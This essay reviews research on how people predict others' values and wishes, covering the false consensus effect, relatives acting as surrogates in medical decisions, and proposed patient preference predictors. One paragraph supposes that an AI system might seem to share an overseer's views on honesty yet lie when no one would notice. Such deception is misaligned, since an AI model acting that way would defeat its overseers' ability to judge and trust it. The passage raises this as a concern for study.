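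Brazilian students who had lived in Spain, Britain or the United States overestimated how much people there cared about power, prestige and success. In Britain they also underestimated how much people valued affection, belonging and support, but overestimated how much they valued beauty, knowledge and maturity. Hanel and colleagues conclude that people are generally more selfless than others believe. Their evidence is strongest in Manchester, and the errors elsewhere do not all fit this pattern.

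They suggest that people get the wrong impression because they meet strangers mainly in shops and at work, and see them in advertisements and the news, where money and success are prominent. They did not test this explanation.

Beliefs about other people's values could affect behavior. Hanel and colleagues cite a 2016 British survey by the Common Cause Foundation, a charity, in which about 74% of people put self-transcendence above self-enhancement. Those who thought others were more selfish were less motivated to take part in civic life. Three of the researchers later showed participants the 74% figure in an experiment with 1,694 people. Seeing it did not change how much civic activity participants reported, their social and environmental concerns or how they intended to vote. The researchers acknowledge that they had mostly asked about past behavior and existing beliefs, which one statistic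 was unlikely to change.

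## Using oneself as a guide to others

An informant who knows little about what most people value can still guess that others share his own values. To measure how much he does this, researchers need three sets of answers to the same questions: his own, his predictions of the target's answers, and the target's actual answers. A match between his own answers and his predictions doesn't prove that he is projecting. A man who loves opera and predicts that his wife loves it may be projecting, or he may have seen her moved by it. He is projecting too much only if his predictions resemble his own answers more than his similarity to the target warrants.

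### The false consensus experiments

In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Each student privately agreed or refused, then estimated how many others would agree. On average, those who agreed estimated that 62.2% would, and those who refused estimated 33.0%. Psychologists call this gap the false consensus effect.

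The effect also appeared when 320 students read about imaginary choices. Those who would let a supermarket use a film of them in a commercial thought 75.6% of their peers would allow it too, while those who would refuse thought 57.3% would allow it. People show the effect when they think their choice is more common than people who chose differently think it is, even if they believe they are in the minority. When another 80 students described themselves on 34 items, the difference in estimates went in the expected direction for 32. It was largest for political expectations, such as whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in war within ten years, and negligible for everyday activities such as playing tennis.

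People who show the effect don't necessarily overestimate how many others agree with them. In the "Eat at Joe's" group, 70% of students agreed to wear the sign, but those who agreed estimated that only 60.8% would. When two groups give different estimates of the same percentage, at least one must be wrong, but that doesn't mean either reasoned badly.

The students also rated the character of one person who had supposedly agreed to wear the sign and one who had refused. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed, while students who had agreed drew slightly stronger ones about the person who refused. This could matter when people judge values, because a judge who thinks almost everyone would choose as she did tends to see a different choice as a sign of an unusual character.

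### One's own answer as evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that the students' estimates might be reasonable. Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, illustrates the argument with a bag of red and blue chips in unknown proportions. Someone who draws a blue chip should estimate a higher share of blue chips in the bag than someone who draws a red one. If the first draw provided no evidence, neither would any later draw, and a person could draw 100,000 chips without learning anything. A student's own choice is likewise a sample of one from the students at Stanford.

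How much should one answer count? Suppose a student has no idea what share of students, p, would wear the sign, so that every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely to her. The chance that any one student agrees is the average of p, which is 1/2. The chance that she and another randomly chosen student both agree is the average of p², which is 1/3. Therefore

P(the other agrees, given that she agrees) = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3

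By the same reasoning, a student who refuses should think there is a 1/3 chance that another student would agree. These figures are close to the 62.2% and 33.0% that Ross and colleagues found. But Stanford students presumably knew something about one another, which would make the justified gap smaller.

Dawes also gives an example in which three people answer two yes-or-no questions. Two say yes to one question and one says yes to the other, but nobody knows which question is the popular one. If a person says yes to a question, it has a 2/3 chance of being the popular one, so she should estimate the share of yes answers as 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. If she says no, she should estimate 4/9. The average squared error of these estimates is 2/81, or about .025. If everyone guessed one half, it would be 1/36, or about .028.

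Not everyone benefits. One of the three people is in the minority on both questions, while the other two are in the majority on both. His squared error is 4/81, or about .049, so he would have done better to guess one half, but he has no way of knowing that he is in the minority.

Dawes's argument depends on the judge not knowing how common the preference is. If a student knew that 60% of students would wear the sign, she should give a random student a 60% chance of agreeing, whatever she would do herself. Projection of this kind substitutes for knowing the base rate and can't produce distinctive accuracy. Projection can do that only if the target resembles the judge in ways that most people don't.

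### How much to project

The right amount of projection depends on how similar judge and target are. Put both people's preferences on a standardized scale, on which the average person is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Let z be the judge's position and x the target's, and let ρ be the true correlation between the positions of judges and targets in pairs of this kind, such as friends. If the judge predicts w times her own position, her expected squared error is

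E(x − wz)² = E(x²) + w²E(z²) − 2wE(xz) = 1 + w² − 2wρ

since x² and z² both average 1 and xz averages ρ. A judge who guesses the average for everyone has w = 0 and an error of 1. The error is smallest when w = ρ, and once w is more than 2ρ, projection is worse than guessing the average. The teacher who estimated her pupils' IQs needed to shrink her estimates for the same reason.

| True correlation between judge and target | Projects a little (w = .2) | Projects a lot (w = .6) | Copies own position (w = 1) | Best possible |
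|---|---|---|---|---|
| −.2 | 1.12 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| .2 | 0.96 | 1.12 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| .5 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

When the judge's and target's answers correlate at .2, a judge who gives her own answer the right weight of .2 reduces her squared error by 4% compared with guessing the average, while one who gives it a weight of .6 increases it by 12%. At a correlation of .5, the judge who uses .6 does better than the one who uses .2. Relying heavily on one's own answers can therefore improve predictions about a spouse but worsen them about a stranger. For the same reason, looking only at targets who happen to agree with the judge, as couples do on some of the dishes they rate, is a poor test of projection.

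The formula assumes that the judge knows the average and nothing else about the target. If she doesn't know the average, her own position also helps her estimate it, as in Dawes's example. If she knows more about the target, she should usually give her own position less weight.

In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, Hoch (1987) compared how much people projected their own attitudes onto others with how much they should have. Participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average graduate school peer, or their spouse. Their predictions correlated .08 with the actual answers for consumers and .51 for spouses. Some of the .51 may come from attitudes that nearly everyone holds.

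Of the people who predicted consumers' attitudes, 63% projected too much, compared with 16% of those who predicted their peers' attitudes and 24% of those who predicted their spouses'. Overall, 65% of participants would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own attitudes. This was often true even of people who overestimated how similar others were to them, because they had trouble finding better information and using it consistently. Consumers were harder to predict by projection because, according to Dawes, the business students' answers were negatively related to the consumers'. When the relationship is negative, any projection makes predictions worse, as the first row of the table shows.

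### When people have better information

In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) accepted that some projection is reasonable and tried to measure the excess. They asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements, such as "I like poetry", and what percentage of adults would agree with each. For each student, they correlated agreement with the statements with the errors in the estimates. A student who projects the right amount should overestimate no more for statements she agrees with than for the others. Dawes's estimates of 5/9 and 4/9 pass this test, because their errors average zero for both yes and no answers.

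The students' estimates did not pass this test, because the average correlation between their answers and their errors was .16. Their answers correlated .18 with the real percentages but .35 with their estimates. Given how widely both sets of percentages varied, these correlations imply that real agreement was about 6 percentage points higher for statements a student agreed with than for other statements, while the students' estimates were about 14 points higher.

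Yet projection also accounted for nearly all of the little accuracy the students had. Their estimates correlated .07 with the real percentages, and the correlation fell to .01 when Krueger and Clement controlled for the students' own answers. People can be right to use their own answers as evidence about others and still give that evidence too much weight.

Some students read an explanation of the bias before estimating, some saw the real percentage after each estimate, and some got both. None of this reduced projection. Seeing the real percentages did lower the average error from about 22 points to 19, apparently because students learned to give less extreme estimates. Pelham, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, adds that large rewards for accuracy don't seem to eliminate the bias either.

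Students with typical views did not project more than those with unusual views, though they should have. The correlation between how typical a student's answers were and how much the student projected was .003. Like Dawes's third person, the students could not tell whether they were unusual.

In a second experiment, 97 students estimated how many people would agree that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". They then learned how another participant, supposedly picked at random by the computer, had answered, and could revise their estimates. Each answer was a sample of one, so the other person's was as informative as their own. But estimates differed by 21 points depending on the student's own answer and by less than 10 depending on the other person's. The students expected the other person to project but didn't correct for their own projection.

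Dawes accepts that giving one's own answer more weight than someone else's is a real form of false consensus. This may be partly excusable, because people know what they meant by their own answer but not what a stranger meant. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* reports that the effect was larger when a question left more room for interpretation. Two people who disagree about how strong the word "terribly" is, for example, may give different estimates because they are in effect answering different questions.

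Krueger and Clement's third experiment tested whether people treat their own choice like any other evidence. They described the sandwich-board study to 222 students, who estimated how many of the original participants had agreed to wear the sign. The students then imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then 20. A person who starts with no information and sees 20 out of 20 agree should estimate about 95%. One more answer, including her own, should then change her estimate by less than 5 points. Students who would have worn the sign estimated 66.7%, and those who would not estimated 51.8%, a gap of about 15 points.

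Another 97 students imagined drawing blue chips from an urn. After the first blue chip, three quarters still estimated that half the chips were blue. People who ignore a single chip but rely heavily on their own choice are probably not reasoning as Dawes describes, even when their estimates are about right. But the experiment may exaggerate how stubborn people are. If half of all students would wear the sign, the chance of meeting 20 in a row who agreed is about one in a million, so a sensible reader might have doubted that the 20 were a random sample.

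Conformity could also explain some of the match between people's choices and their estimates, if people choose what they think is common. In the same experiment, 43% of the students who answered after reading about the others said they would wear the sign, compared with 31% of those who answered before. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is too large to rule out conformity. Krueger (2002) concludes that people project their own attitudes onto others far more often than they adopt other people's.

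Projection can also lead people to neglect what someone has told them. Hodges, Johnsen and Scott (2002) found that people who had talked with a partner about studying rated the partner's study habits much like their own. The number of bad habits the partner had mentioned made no significant difference to the ratings. People can also project when they know what someone chose. Orhun and Urminsky, in *Conditional Projection*, give the example of a voter whose colleague supports John McCain over Barack Obama. The voter knows which candidate the colleague prefers, but not whether the colleague likes or detests Obama, and people tend to guess this from their own opinions.

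Averaging many people's estimates can cancel out much of the bias. The research blog Data Colada describes a grocery survey in which buyers of every product gave higher estimates of how many people bought it than non-buyers did. Yet the average of everyone's estimates correlated .95 with the actual figures. This can happen because products with more buyers get more of the higher estimates. If buyers of any product always guessed 60% and non-buyers always guessed 30%, the average guess would be 30% plus 0.3 times the percentage who buy it, so the averages would put the products in exactly the right order.

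### Projection onto one's own group and other groups

People project more onto groups they belong to than onto other groups. *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups* (Robbins and Krueger, 2005) is a meta-analysis of this effect. Across its 48 studies, people's descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of .46 with their descriptions of their own group and .13 with their descriptions of another group, according to *'They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me'* (Riketta and Sacramento, 2008).

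Projecting more onto one's own group than onto other groups would make sense if people were usually more like members of their own group. But Robbins and Krueger found that projection onto one's own group was stronger for laboratory groups than for real social groups. People assigned to groups at random are on average no more like their own group than the other one, so they have no reason to project more onto their own.

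In two experiments by Riketta and Sacramento, students described another group as more like themselves when it was cooperating with their own group than when it was competing. In the first, 49 students in Germany read about invented workgroups, and in the second, students judged a psychology department at another university. Riketta and Sacramento also describe research by Daniel Ames, who found in 2004 that people who feel generally similar to a group assume that its members share their habits and attitudes.

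Cooperation and a general feeling of similarity are unreliable guides to ρ. Two companies may compete for a contract because they want the same thing. A manager who assumes her rivals are unlike her could misjudge their aims by projecting too little.

### Assumed similarity in values

People seem to project most on traits that are closely tied to values. *Seeing Me, Seeing You* (Thielmann, Hilbig and Zettler, 2020) combined earlier research with nine new studies of assumed similarity, the link between how people rate themselves and how they rate others. Of the six personality traits studied, the link was strongest for honesty–humility, which includes sincerity, fairness and modesty, followed by openness to experience. *Trait-Specificity Versus Global Positivity* (Thielmann, Rau and Locke, 2022) reports average correlations of .42 for honesty–humility and .29 for openness, compared with .01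 to .12 for the other four traits. When people rated strangers, the average for openness was only .14.

When people knew almost nothing about the target, the only traits they consistently projected were those tied to values. If they were using themselves to fill in whatever they couldn't see, they should have projected every trait. Real similarity and shared group membership didn't explain the results either. Thielmann and colleagues suggest that traits tied to values are central to people's identities, and that people assume others share them.

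Another explanation is that kind people rate everyone kindly. A generous judge might call strangers honest because she rates them well on everything, not because she projects her own honesty onto them. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Do people perceive others as being similar to themselves?* (2022) reports two studies that tested this, with 2,287 and 3,563 participants. Each participant rated ten strangers after seeing screenshots of social media profiles or videos.

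Correcting for the general favorability of the ratings weakened assumed similarity considerably. In the first study, it remained only for honesty–humility and openness, and was large enough to matter on only one of the two self-report questionnaires. In the second study, it was still stronger for traits more closely tied to values after the researchers controlled for each trait's desirability. The evidence that people project value-related traits most is therefore fairly good, but the effect is probably much smaller than a correlation of .42 suggests.

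These studies measured personality traits, so they don't show directly that someone who puts security above achievement expects strangers to do the same. They are also consistent with the finding that residents of Greater Manchester thought their neighbors cared less about others than they themselves did. Everyone could rate their neighbors as less caring than themselves, while the most caring people still rated their neighbors higher than other people rated theirs.

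Dawes's argument gives people no obvious reason to project their own level of honesty onto others more than, say, their level of extraversion. A judge's own position is a sample of one in both cases. It should count for more with honesty only if she is less sure how honest people are in general than how extraverted they are.

### When the judge does not know how similar the target is

A judge rarely knows ρ, but she can still choose a sensible weight. Because the expected error is linear in ρ, the best weight is the average of the correlations she thinks possible. If .6 and −.2 seem equally likely, she should use .2. With a friend, she can improve this estimate by comparing her past answers with the friend's. Krueger writes that projection generally makes people more accurate but leads to errors in "empathy gaps", where the judge's state differs from the target's. For example, someone who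 has just eaten may be a poor guide to what a hungry person will do.

An overseer has less evidence when judging an AI system than when judging a person. Few people have much experience of guessing an AI system's aims and then finding out whether they were right. She can compare her answers with the system's on questions she can check, but they may agree for reasons that don't apply to the questions she can't check. For example, the system might agree with her about honesty because it has learned what people say about it, and that would be little evidence of whether it will lie when no one would notice.

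A judge worried about projecting too much onto another person can guess the average instead, but when the target is a machine, guessing what the average person wants is also projection, from people in general. The formula's baseline error of 1 holds only for targets from the population whose average the judge knows, and Dawes's argument also requires the judge and target to come from the same population. A blue chip drawn from one bag is evidence about another bag only if there is reason to think the two have similar contents.

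## Relatives predicting medical wishes

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital cannot decide for themselves when an important treatment decision is due. Some are unconscious, and others are delirious or have dementia. A surrogate, usually a close relative, then has to say whether doctors should restart the patient's heart or treat an otherwise fatal infection.

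Surrogates are usually told to use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen if he were able, regardless of their own opinion of the treatment. If the patient has left clear instructions, the surrogate should follow those instead. If nobody knows anything about his wishes or values, the surrogate should choose what a reasonable person would want.

Many patients leave no instructions. *Surrogate Decision Making* (Frey, Hertwig and Herzog, 2014) cites a study of 16,678 Americans who had died, only 10% of whom had a living will, though other studies found shares as high as 71%. Living wills are also often too vague to settle a particular decision. If the patient has not named a surrogate either, the law in Switzerland and many American states gives the decision first to the spouse, then to adult children, parents and siblings.

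### Comparing patients' and relatives' answers

Nobody can check a surrogate's choice against the wishes of an unconscious patient, so researchers study people who can still answer. One person reads about imaginary medical situations and marks which treatments he would want. A relative, in another room, marks what she thinks he would want. Frey and colleagues, for example, asked whether the person would want antibiotics for pneumonia if an accident had left him in a persistent vegetative state.

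*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of this kind, covering 151 situations and 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. Those chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those assigned as next of kin, nor were surrogates more accurate if they had discussed the patient's wishes with the patient beforehand.

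Surprisingly, discussion didn't help, possibly because people talk about their wishes in general terms. A man who tells his wife that he never wants to be a burden has told her something important about his values, but she still has to guess whether he would accept antibiotics if he were in a coma.

Frey and colleagues tested whether relatives predict a patient's wishes more accurately as a group. They recruited 64 Swiss families and randomly picked one member of each to play the patient. That person imagined 24 situations, which combined eight states of health with three life-threatening complications, and accepted or refused treatment in each. The other members predicted these choices separately, then discussed them and agreed on a joint prediction. The researchers also combined the separate predictions by majority vote.

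The surrogate the patient had chosen was right 68% of the time, the relative the law would have appointed 70%, family discussion 71%, and the majority vote 72%. A relative picked at random would have been right 67% of the time. None of the differences among the first four methods was statistically reliable.

A vote can't remove errors that the whole family shares. Its small advantage here also depends on how the researchers treated ties, which made up 17% of the votes. They expected relatives to lean toward treatment, so they counted every tie as a refusal. Counting ties as acceptances would have lowered accuracy to 64%. Breaking ties by coin toss would have given about 68%, hardly better than asking one relative.

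Physicians seem to be no better than relatives at predicting patients' wishes. Frey and colleagues cite a figure of 65% from an earlier study by Uhlmann and others, but warn against comparing it closely with their own results because the situations differed.

People care about more than accuracy when choosing a surrogate. In a separate study, Frey and colleagues asked 618 people online and 50 people in retirement homes how they would want such a decision made. Both groups liked the idea of a surrogate named by the patient best, with a family discussion and a family vote next. They liked a statistical rule based on similar patients least, although such rules have been at least as accurate as relatives.

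### Errors toward treatment and toward one's own wishes

Relatives' accuracy depended much more on the situation than on who decided. Frey and colleagues sorted their 24 situations into three groups of eight according to what the patients wanted. The last column of the table shows how often a judge would have been right by giving the most common answer to each question.

| What patients wanted | Accuracy of relatives | Always giving the most common answer |
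|---|---|---|
| More than 66% wanted treatment | 85% | More than 66% |
| More than 66% refused treatment | 70% | More than 66% |
| Neither answer had a clear majority | 60% | 50–66% |

Relatives predicted much more accurately where most patients wanted treatment than where most refused it. When in doubt, they tended to predict that the patient would want treatment. This happened whether the chosen surrogate, the legal surrogate or the whole family discussing it together made the prediction.

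Projection alone can't explain the treatment bias. The role of patient was assigned at random within each family, so patients and relatives should have wanted treatment for themselves about equally often. If relatives had just copied their own wishes, they would have predicted treatment about as often as patients chose it. Perhaps they were being cautious, because wrongly letting a patient die can't be undone. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that families often try to prolong a patient's life out of guilt, religious belief or unreasonable hope of improvement. Some of these relatives may know that the patient would refuse treatment.

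Relatives also project their own wishes onto patients. In 2001, Fagerlin and colleagues asked people what medical treatment a close relative or friend would want and what they themselves would want. Some were students predicting for a parent, and others were surrogates chosen by elderly outpatients. Their predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the other person's, and most of their errors came from assuming that the other person agreed with them.

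Surrogates would not necessarily predict better if they stopped projecting their own wishes onto patients, because they may have nothing better to go on. Fagerlin and colleagues found that surrogates' predictions were right more often when they matched the surrogates' own wishes, as one would expect if surrogates and patients tend to want similar things.

### What an accuracy of 68% means

With two possible answers, 68% is better than the 50% expected from random guessing, but that standard is too easy. In the Swiss families, a judge who knew only the most common answer to each question would have been right at least 61% of the time, and perhaps considerably more often. A 2000 study by Smucker and others directly compared elderly patients' chosen surrogates, who were right 74% of the time, with a rule that always gave the most common preference, which was right 75% of the time. Another rule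 reached 79%, but its designers acknowledged that they had tested it on easier questions.

Relatives can be right about as often as a rule that always predicts the most common wish, but make different mistakes. Suppose that 75 of 100 patients have that wish. The rule is right about those 75 and wrong about the other 25. Relatives who are right about 64 of the 75 and 10 of the 25 score 74%, about the same as the rule. They show some distinctive accuracy, since they are right about 40% of the patients the rule gets wrong, but they also wrongly predict an unusual wish for 11 patients who have the common one.

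Base rates also differ widely from one medical question to another. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* (Vilpert, Meier and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,430 Swiss people aged 58 and over. It found that 92.2% would forgo treatment to prolong life with a high risk of permanent mental incapacity, while 58.6% would want resuscitation. An accuracy of 68% would be poor on the first question and fairly good on the second, so an average over many situations is hard to interpret without the base rates.

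Patients' wishes also change. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only 70% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable over time. In a 2014 review, Auriemma and colleagues found that the stable share was above 70% in most studies, and that refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it.

If random errors caused all the instability, the earlier formula for yes-or-no questions implies that a surrogate who knew every true preference would be right about 82% of the time on average. Some patients really change their minds, so the limit in paired studies is probably between 82% and 100%, and 68% is well below that range.

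Real change in a patient's wishes matters more outside the studies, because the decision may come years after anyone last asked him. At face value, a patient's own earlier answer predicts his later one only about as well as a relative does (70% against 68%), though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different people and questions. Funer and Hempeler would also object that a living will is more than a prediction. They follow the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who regard it as an act of choice, with a moral authority that evidence about preferences lacks.

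The wishes that relatives are asked to predict may also rest on mistaken beliefs about treatment. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) asked 1,469 older Swiss people how likely a 70-year-old is to leave hospital alive after resuscitation outside a hospital. The true rate in Switzerland is below 8%. Only 9.3% picked the correct range, 0–25%, from four options, which is fewer than would have done so by guessing. Those who picked it were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjusting for age, health and education.

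Those who knew the odds may have differed in other ways too, but Meier and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which most patients declined resuscitation once someone had explained them. So a wife could know what her husband hopes for, know that resuscitation probably wouldn't achieve it, and predict that he would refuse it. If he had ticked "yes" because he believed resuscitation usually works, the researchers would mark her wrong. Under substituted judgment, she should choose what he would choose if he were competent to decide, and it seems odd to exclude the facts his doctor would have told him.

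### A Swiss model that was more accurate than partners

If a simple rule can predict patients' wishes as well as relatives can, a statistical model with more information might do better. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The simplest model used demographic facts such as age and sex. Another added information likely to be in medical records, and a third also used answers about personal attitudes, such as how important it was not to be a burden or not to die alone.

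The researchers trained each model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had served once as the test. The best accuracy was 70.6%. All three models predicted the participants' choice more accurately than the participants' partners did.

*When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure by an AI researcher and an emergency physician, reports an accuracy of around 58% for the partners, among about 800 participants in couples. The demographic model scored above 60%, and demographic facts were the strongest predictors of what people wanted.

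The models look less impressive when compared with the base rate. Vilpert and colleagues found that 58.6% of respondents wanted resuscitation, and Meier and colleagues found that 65.2% did, both using data from the same Swiss survey program. The two analyses left out different respondents, and Meier and colleagues weighted theirs to represent the population, which may explain some of the difference. If Starke and colleagues' participants answered similarly, guessing that every patient wanted resuscitation would have been right between 59% and 65% of the time, equaling or beating the partners without any data about the patient. The best model would have improved on that by between 5 and 12 percentage points, and the demographic model possibly not at all.

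The partners' 58% may also understate what they knew. According to Code & Cure, a good number of them answered "I don't know", and the figure depends heavily on how the researchers scored those answers. If 15% of partners gave that answer and all of them were counted as wrong, the partners who did make a prediction would have been right 68% of the time (58 ÷ 85), the same as the surrogates in Shalowitz and colleagues' review. A partner who admits she doesn't know may also be more useful to a doctor than one who guesses, because the doctor can look for other evidence.

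The podcast's hosts concluded that couples should talk more about these decisions. That is sensible, but Shalowitz and colleagues' results give little reason to think that just any conversation will help partners predict each other's wishes more accurately.

### Models trained on a patient's own writings

The Swiss study is the latest version of an idea that the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler worked out in detail in 2014. They proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that uses the answers of demographically similar people to infer what a patient would want. A hospital could use the prediction to start a discussion, or as a default that the family could overrule.

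Critics objected that even accurate predictions of this sort would not respect the patient as an individual. If a model predicts that a woman would refuse treatment because most women of her age and religion do, her own reasons play no part. In reply, Brian Earp and others proposed a personalized predictor, a language model further trained on the patient's emails, blog posts, medical records and perhaps answers to questions about hypothetical treatment decisions. Doctors and relatives could ask this "digital twin" what the patient would want.

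Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the proposal against its critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They argue that it could be more accurate than both relatives and demographic models, and that it might relieve relatives of some of the stress of deciding alone. They accept that language models can change their answers when a question is reworded, but point out that people do too. They answer the objection that nobody could confirm the model's prediction for an unconscious patient by pointing out that nobody could confirm a relative's either. Researchers can test both kinds of prediction by asking patients who can still answer what they would want in imaginary situations. Where possible, researchers could also ask people shortly before they lose capacity and check whether a model given only earlier data predicted their answers.

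Marchegiani (2026) rejects the proposal in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If a patient's writings contain evidence that bears on the decision, Marchegiani argues, relatives and doctors should read it themselves, because training a model on it throws away context such as when the patient wrote something, to whom, and whether he was joking. If the writings contain no such evidence, the model will still produce an answer in the patient's style. That answer will come from what the underlying model has learned about people in general, but a distressed family may take it for his own view.

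Marchegiani would instead build a search tool. It would find relevant passages in the patient's writings and show them word for word with their date and source, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family would then weigh the passages with the doctors.

The second half of the dilemma is the stronger. A model that sounds like the patient even when it has no personal information to draw on is dangerous, and relatives would need some way to tell when this was happening. The first half overlooks cases where no single passage in the patient's writings settles the matter but hundreds are slightly relevant. A man may never have mentioned ventilators, but he may have complained for years about depending on others and turned down every operation he could avoid. A search tool would return either very few passages or a great many, and the family would have to work out what they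 implied together. They might assume his wishes matched their own, as people did when they rated a partner's study habits as similar to their own regardless of what the partner had told them. A fair test of whether a model would combine such clues better would compare its predictions with those of relatives who had read the passages, and with the most common answer.

Both sides also discuss the digital twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews, which were about 85% accurate by one measure. Earp and colleagues find this encouraging, while Marchegiani replies that the twins were given the whole interview, and that a model trained on years of messages would probably do worse. But the 85% is relative to how consistently the participants themselves answered the same questions. The twins matched a little under 70% of the participants' answers, and the questions were unrelated to medical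 treatment.

As of April 2026, nobody had completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of what Earp and colleagues propose. They describe the Swiss model as a preliminary version, but it used survey answers and records, so its results are weak evidence of what a language model could learn from someone's emails. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025) reports that no preference predictor had entered clinical care in the 18 years since the first proposal. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues attribute this to the predictors' design, which gives a few general preferences and takes no account of the clinical setting, the time available or the people involved.

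The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes an early prototype of a related system that learns from a person's answers to imaginary situations. The prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. That is far above 68%, but hard to interpret without knowing how often participants gave the most common answer. If they agreed with one another as much as the Swiss did about treatment with a high risk of permanent mental incapacity, always giving that answer would have scored 92%.

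A user's agreement may also not show that a model predicted his wishes correctly, because a well-argued account of those wishes may persuade him, especially if he had no firm opinion before. In the related project *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to tell users what it thought they would choose about resuscitation, and to justify this from their stated goals and past decisions.

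Ballantyne and Style suggest letting a model draft a person's living will while he can still correct it, an attractive idea that Earp and colleagues welcome. Once he has approved the document, it records his own choice, and doctors no longer have to rely on a prediction. But because of the same difficulty, the number of corrections he makes would not be a good measure of the model's accuracy. Measuring accuracy would require him to write down his answers before he saw the draft.

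## Whether effort, practice or expertise helps

Relatives who had discussed a patient's wishes predicted them no more accurately than relatives who had not, so it is unclear what would make someone a better judge of other people. Researchers have tried telling judges to imagine the other person's point of view, letting them ask questions, correcting their mistakes and paying them for accuracy.

### Imagining the other person's point of view

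People often try to understand someone by imagining that person's perspective. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether this makes them more accurate. The researchers expected that it would. They also described one of their tests to each of 336 people online, and 68% predicted that judges who tried to adopt the other person's perspective would do better than judges without instructions.

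In the first 15 experiments, the targets were strangers in photographs or short films. Participants named the emotion in a face or posture, chose a word for what a pair of eyes expressed, or tried to tell real smiles from fake ones and true answers from lies. Participants told to imagine being the target reported trying harder to see things from the target's side, and in most of the experiments they took longer. But they scored 0.26 standard deviations lower than those not told to do this. In the first experiment, for example, they recognized 17.9 of 24 facial expressions, and the others recognized 19.1.

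Judges can learn little about a stranger from a photograph, so the next nine experiments mostly used romantic partners or strangers who had just introduced themselves. Participants predicted each other's ratings of activities, films, sexist jokes, dating videos, works of art and opinions. In one experiment, pairs of business students acted out a performance review, and then each guessed what the other had thought of it. Imagining the other person's perspective again didn't help. It made the average error slightly larger (by 0.16 standard deviations) and had no significant effect on the number of exact matches or on the correlation between predictions and answers.

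Across all 25 experiments, telling people to imagine the target's perspective lowered their accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who imagined the target's perspective would still score higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 44% of the time. The harm was small and inconsistent. On the test of real and fake smiles, the instruction significantly lowered scores in one experiment and significantly raised them when the researchers repeated it. The experiments are stronger evidence that the instruction doesn't reliably help than that it does harm.

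Imagining another person's perspective can make people rely less on their own views without making their predictions more accurate. In one experiment with couples, it lowered the correlation between people's own opinions and their predictions from .57 to .37, but barely changed the correlation between their predictions and their partner's answers (.46, compared with .48 without instructions). Eyal and colleagues also told some people to assume that the other person saw everything as they did. Those people projected their own views much more, but were not significantly less accurate. Like the surrogates who relied on their own wishes, they may have had no better information to use.

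The instruction had no reliable effect on confidence overall. It made people somewhat less confident when judging strangers in pictures, and made no significant difference when they were judging a partner or someone they had met. In those later experiments, people were far too confident whether or not they received the instruction. Members of couples who didn't receive it thought they had matched 23.6 of their partner's 37 activity ratings on average, but had matched 11.9. The results were similar for the couples in Swann and Gill's study, who had rated the same activities two decades earlier.

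People who weren't told to take the target's perspective were still trying to work out what the target thought, since that was the task. The experiments therefore tested whether extra perspective taking helps someone who is already making a prediction. A manager who never thinks about how her staff will react to a decision might still benefit from doing so.

### Asking

In the last experiment, Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 opinion statements. Some predictors received no further instructions. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. A third group spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

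| What the predicting partner did | Average error | Correlation with partner's answers | Exactly right (of 20) | Thought they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 1.46 | .50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | .39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 1.15–1.21 | .65–.66 | 6.4–7.4 | 13.5–14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | .81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

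Asking about all 20 statements reduced the average error by 40%. People who asked about half the statements were more accurate than people without instructions only on that half. But the statements came from a set that researchers had chosen to be unrelated to one another. A judge might learn more from a question about a person's values, because one value can affect many choices.

The test was almost bound to favor asking, because people heard their partner's opinions only minutes before predicting them. More surprisingly, they got only 8.6 of the 20 exactly right. They had to turn spoken answers into numbers, guessing whether "I suppose so" meant a 1 or a 2.

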